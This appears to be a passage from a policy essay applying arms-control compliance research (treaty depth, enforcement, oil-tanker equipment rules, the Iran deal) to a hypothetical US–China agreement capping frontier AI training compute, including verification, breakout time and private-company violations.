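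Vague wording causes trouble. Within a week of signing their memorandum in June 2026, the United States and Iran disagreed publicly about whether inspectors could visit enrichment sites before a final deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating* (2026). But governments may also choose vague wording because they disagree and each hopes to impose its own reading later.

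Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, object that high compliance may show only that treaties require little, because states choose which promises to make. They measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, and argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

In one model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%, because a country would then gain more from cheating than it would lose from the retaliation.

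Downs and colleagues find few deep arms agreements during the Cold War. The 1972 agreement on strategic weapons froze American land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. Its successor, signed in 1979, allowed each side to increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%. They question whether even the INF Treaty was deep, because the Soviet Union was changing so much politically that it might have cut its missiles anyway.

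The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required a lot of its members, and they often cheated. Japan broke it systematically, and the United States built two aircraft carriers about 3,000 tons over the limit. American officials missed most of Japan's violations and did little about the ones they knew of.

Defenders of the more optimistic view reply that retaliation often does more harm than the violation it punishes, and that sanctions work mainly against weak countries. This is a serious problem for any AI agreement between the United States and China, since neither is weak. Downs and colleagues themselves accept that new ideas, prices and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

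Another reply is that compliance and usefulness are different, a distinction reflected in the title of Raustiala's *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (2000). A country that promises to halve its pollution and cuts it by 30% has broken its promise, but it has done more than one that promised a 5% cut and delivered it.

A shallow limit can also become deep. A cap on AI training compute set slightly above today's largest runs would barely constrain developers this year, but it would restrict them severely if they wanted to use ten times as much compute a few years later. Early compliance would then be weak evidence that states would continue to comply.

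Later research gives Downs and colleagues some support. According to *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties outside trade and finance have mostly failed to achieve their aims, and that enforcement is the main design feature that might help. The Iran deal also fits the argument made by Downs and colleagues, because it required a lot of Iran and provided for automatic sanctions if Iran didn't comply.

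The best case for combining the two approaches comes from efforts to control oil pollution from ships. For more than 20 years, governments tried to limit how much oil tankers discharged at sea, and tankers exceeded the limits by three to thirty times. A 1978 treaty instead required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, which kept it from mixing with oil. Inspectors could check the tanks in port, and a port could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Transparency and punishment both mattered, and punishment was easy to apply because the rule covered equipment that inspectors could see. Rules based on counting AI chips have the same advantage over rules about how developers use the chips.

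### Would a US–China agreement on AI hold?

The cases support six conditions for a lasting agreement. The last column applies them to a possible limit on frontier training.

| Condition | Evidence | United States and China, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each side can find cheating early | Iran's declared plants, unlike North Korea's secret enrichment | Partly met for large data centres, not for hidden sites or the use of chips |
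| Detection and response take less than the breakout time | Iran deal | Probably not met |
| Both sides keep gaining from the deal | New START | Unclear |
| The deal can survive a change of government | Agreed Framework and Iran deal | Not met |
| Other countries are covered or far behind | INF Treaty and New START | Mostly met for now |
| Governments control the people who could break it | Oil tankers | Not met in the United States, uncertain in China |

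Timing may be the hardest condition to meet. A large illegal training run could take only about 100 days, and the inspections Shavit proposes might not catch it until a month after it ended. Detection that late could still deter a state that expected to profit from its model over many years, but it would come too late if the finished model gave a permanent advantage.

However, a rival that had kept its chips could respond to a violation by restarting training at once. If it discovered the violation after 60 days, it would be roughly 60 days behind. How much such a short lead in AI is worth remains unsettled. A government that thinks two months could be decisive should insist that both sides dismantle or lock away chips, which would lengthen the breakout time, while one that expects slower progress could accept inspections and a right to restart.

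The gains from a freeze would also be hard to balance, because it would preserve the American lead. China would gain less than the United States and have more reason to cheat, unless the United States compensated it with chips or other benefits.

American politics is a further risk. The Senate had not ratified the Agreed Framework or the Iran deal, which made them easier to abandon. Ratification doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last, since the United States also left the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved. An agreement would be better protected if both sides stood to lose something by leaving. The United States could deliver chips in instalments as long as China respected the limits, and China could suspend its supply of minerals if the United States withdrew.

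MIRI thinks the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. Until then, at least, third countries are a smaller problem than they were for New START.

### Promises about private companies

The United States and Russia owned the missiles they limited, but private companies build most frontier AI models. A government that promises to limit training is therefore promising that its companies will obey. To make that promise believable, it needs a domestic law that caps training runs, gives inspectors access to private data centres and sets penalties severe enough to deter a very rich company.

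Governments often avoid enforcing rules against their own industries. Downs and colleagues describe fishing agreements that failed because states saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen when other countries' fleets were likely to ignore the rules. In trade, political leaders deliberately kept penalties low so that they could protect an industry that pressured them enough. AI developers could likewise tell Washington that their Chinese competitors are cheating and that strict enforcement would make the United States lose its lead.

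China's government has more power over its companies, but it may still not know what they are doing. Because of that power, if a Chinese developer carried out a secret training run, Washington would have to decide whether the company had disobeyed Beijing or followed its instructions. Beijing could ask the same question about an American company with military contracts.

Even a small risk that companies disobey their governments could end an agreement with harsh penalties. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance per period of breaking the limit without their government's knowledge. The chance that at least one does so in a given period is almost 10%. If any violation ends the deal for good, this risk alone cuts the time allowed for detecting deliberate cheating from six periods to three, as in the earlier example.

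An agreement could give the government a fixed period, say two weeks, to stop the run, hand over the logs and lock the company's chips. If the government complied, the agreement would continue and the company would pay the penalty. If it refused, its rival could treat the violation as the state's own and restart training. The deadline would have to be short, because a government secretly behind the run could use the time to finish it.
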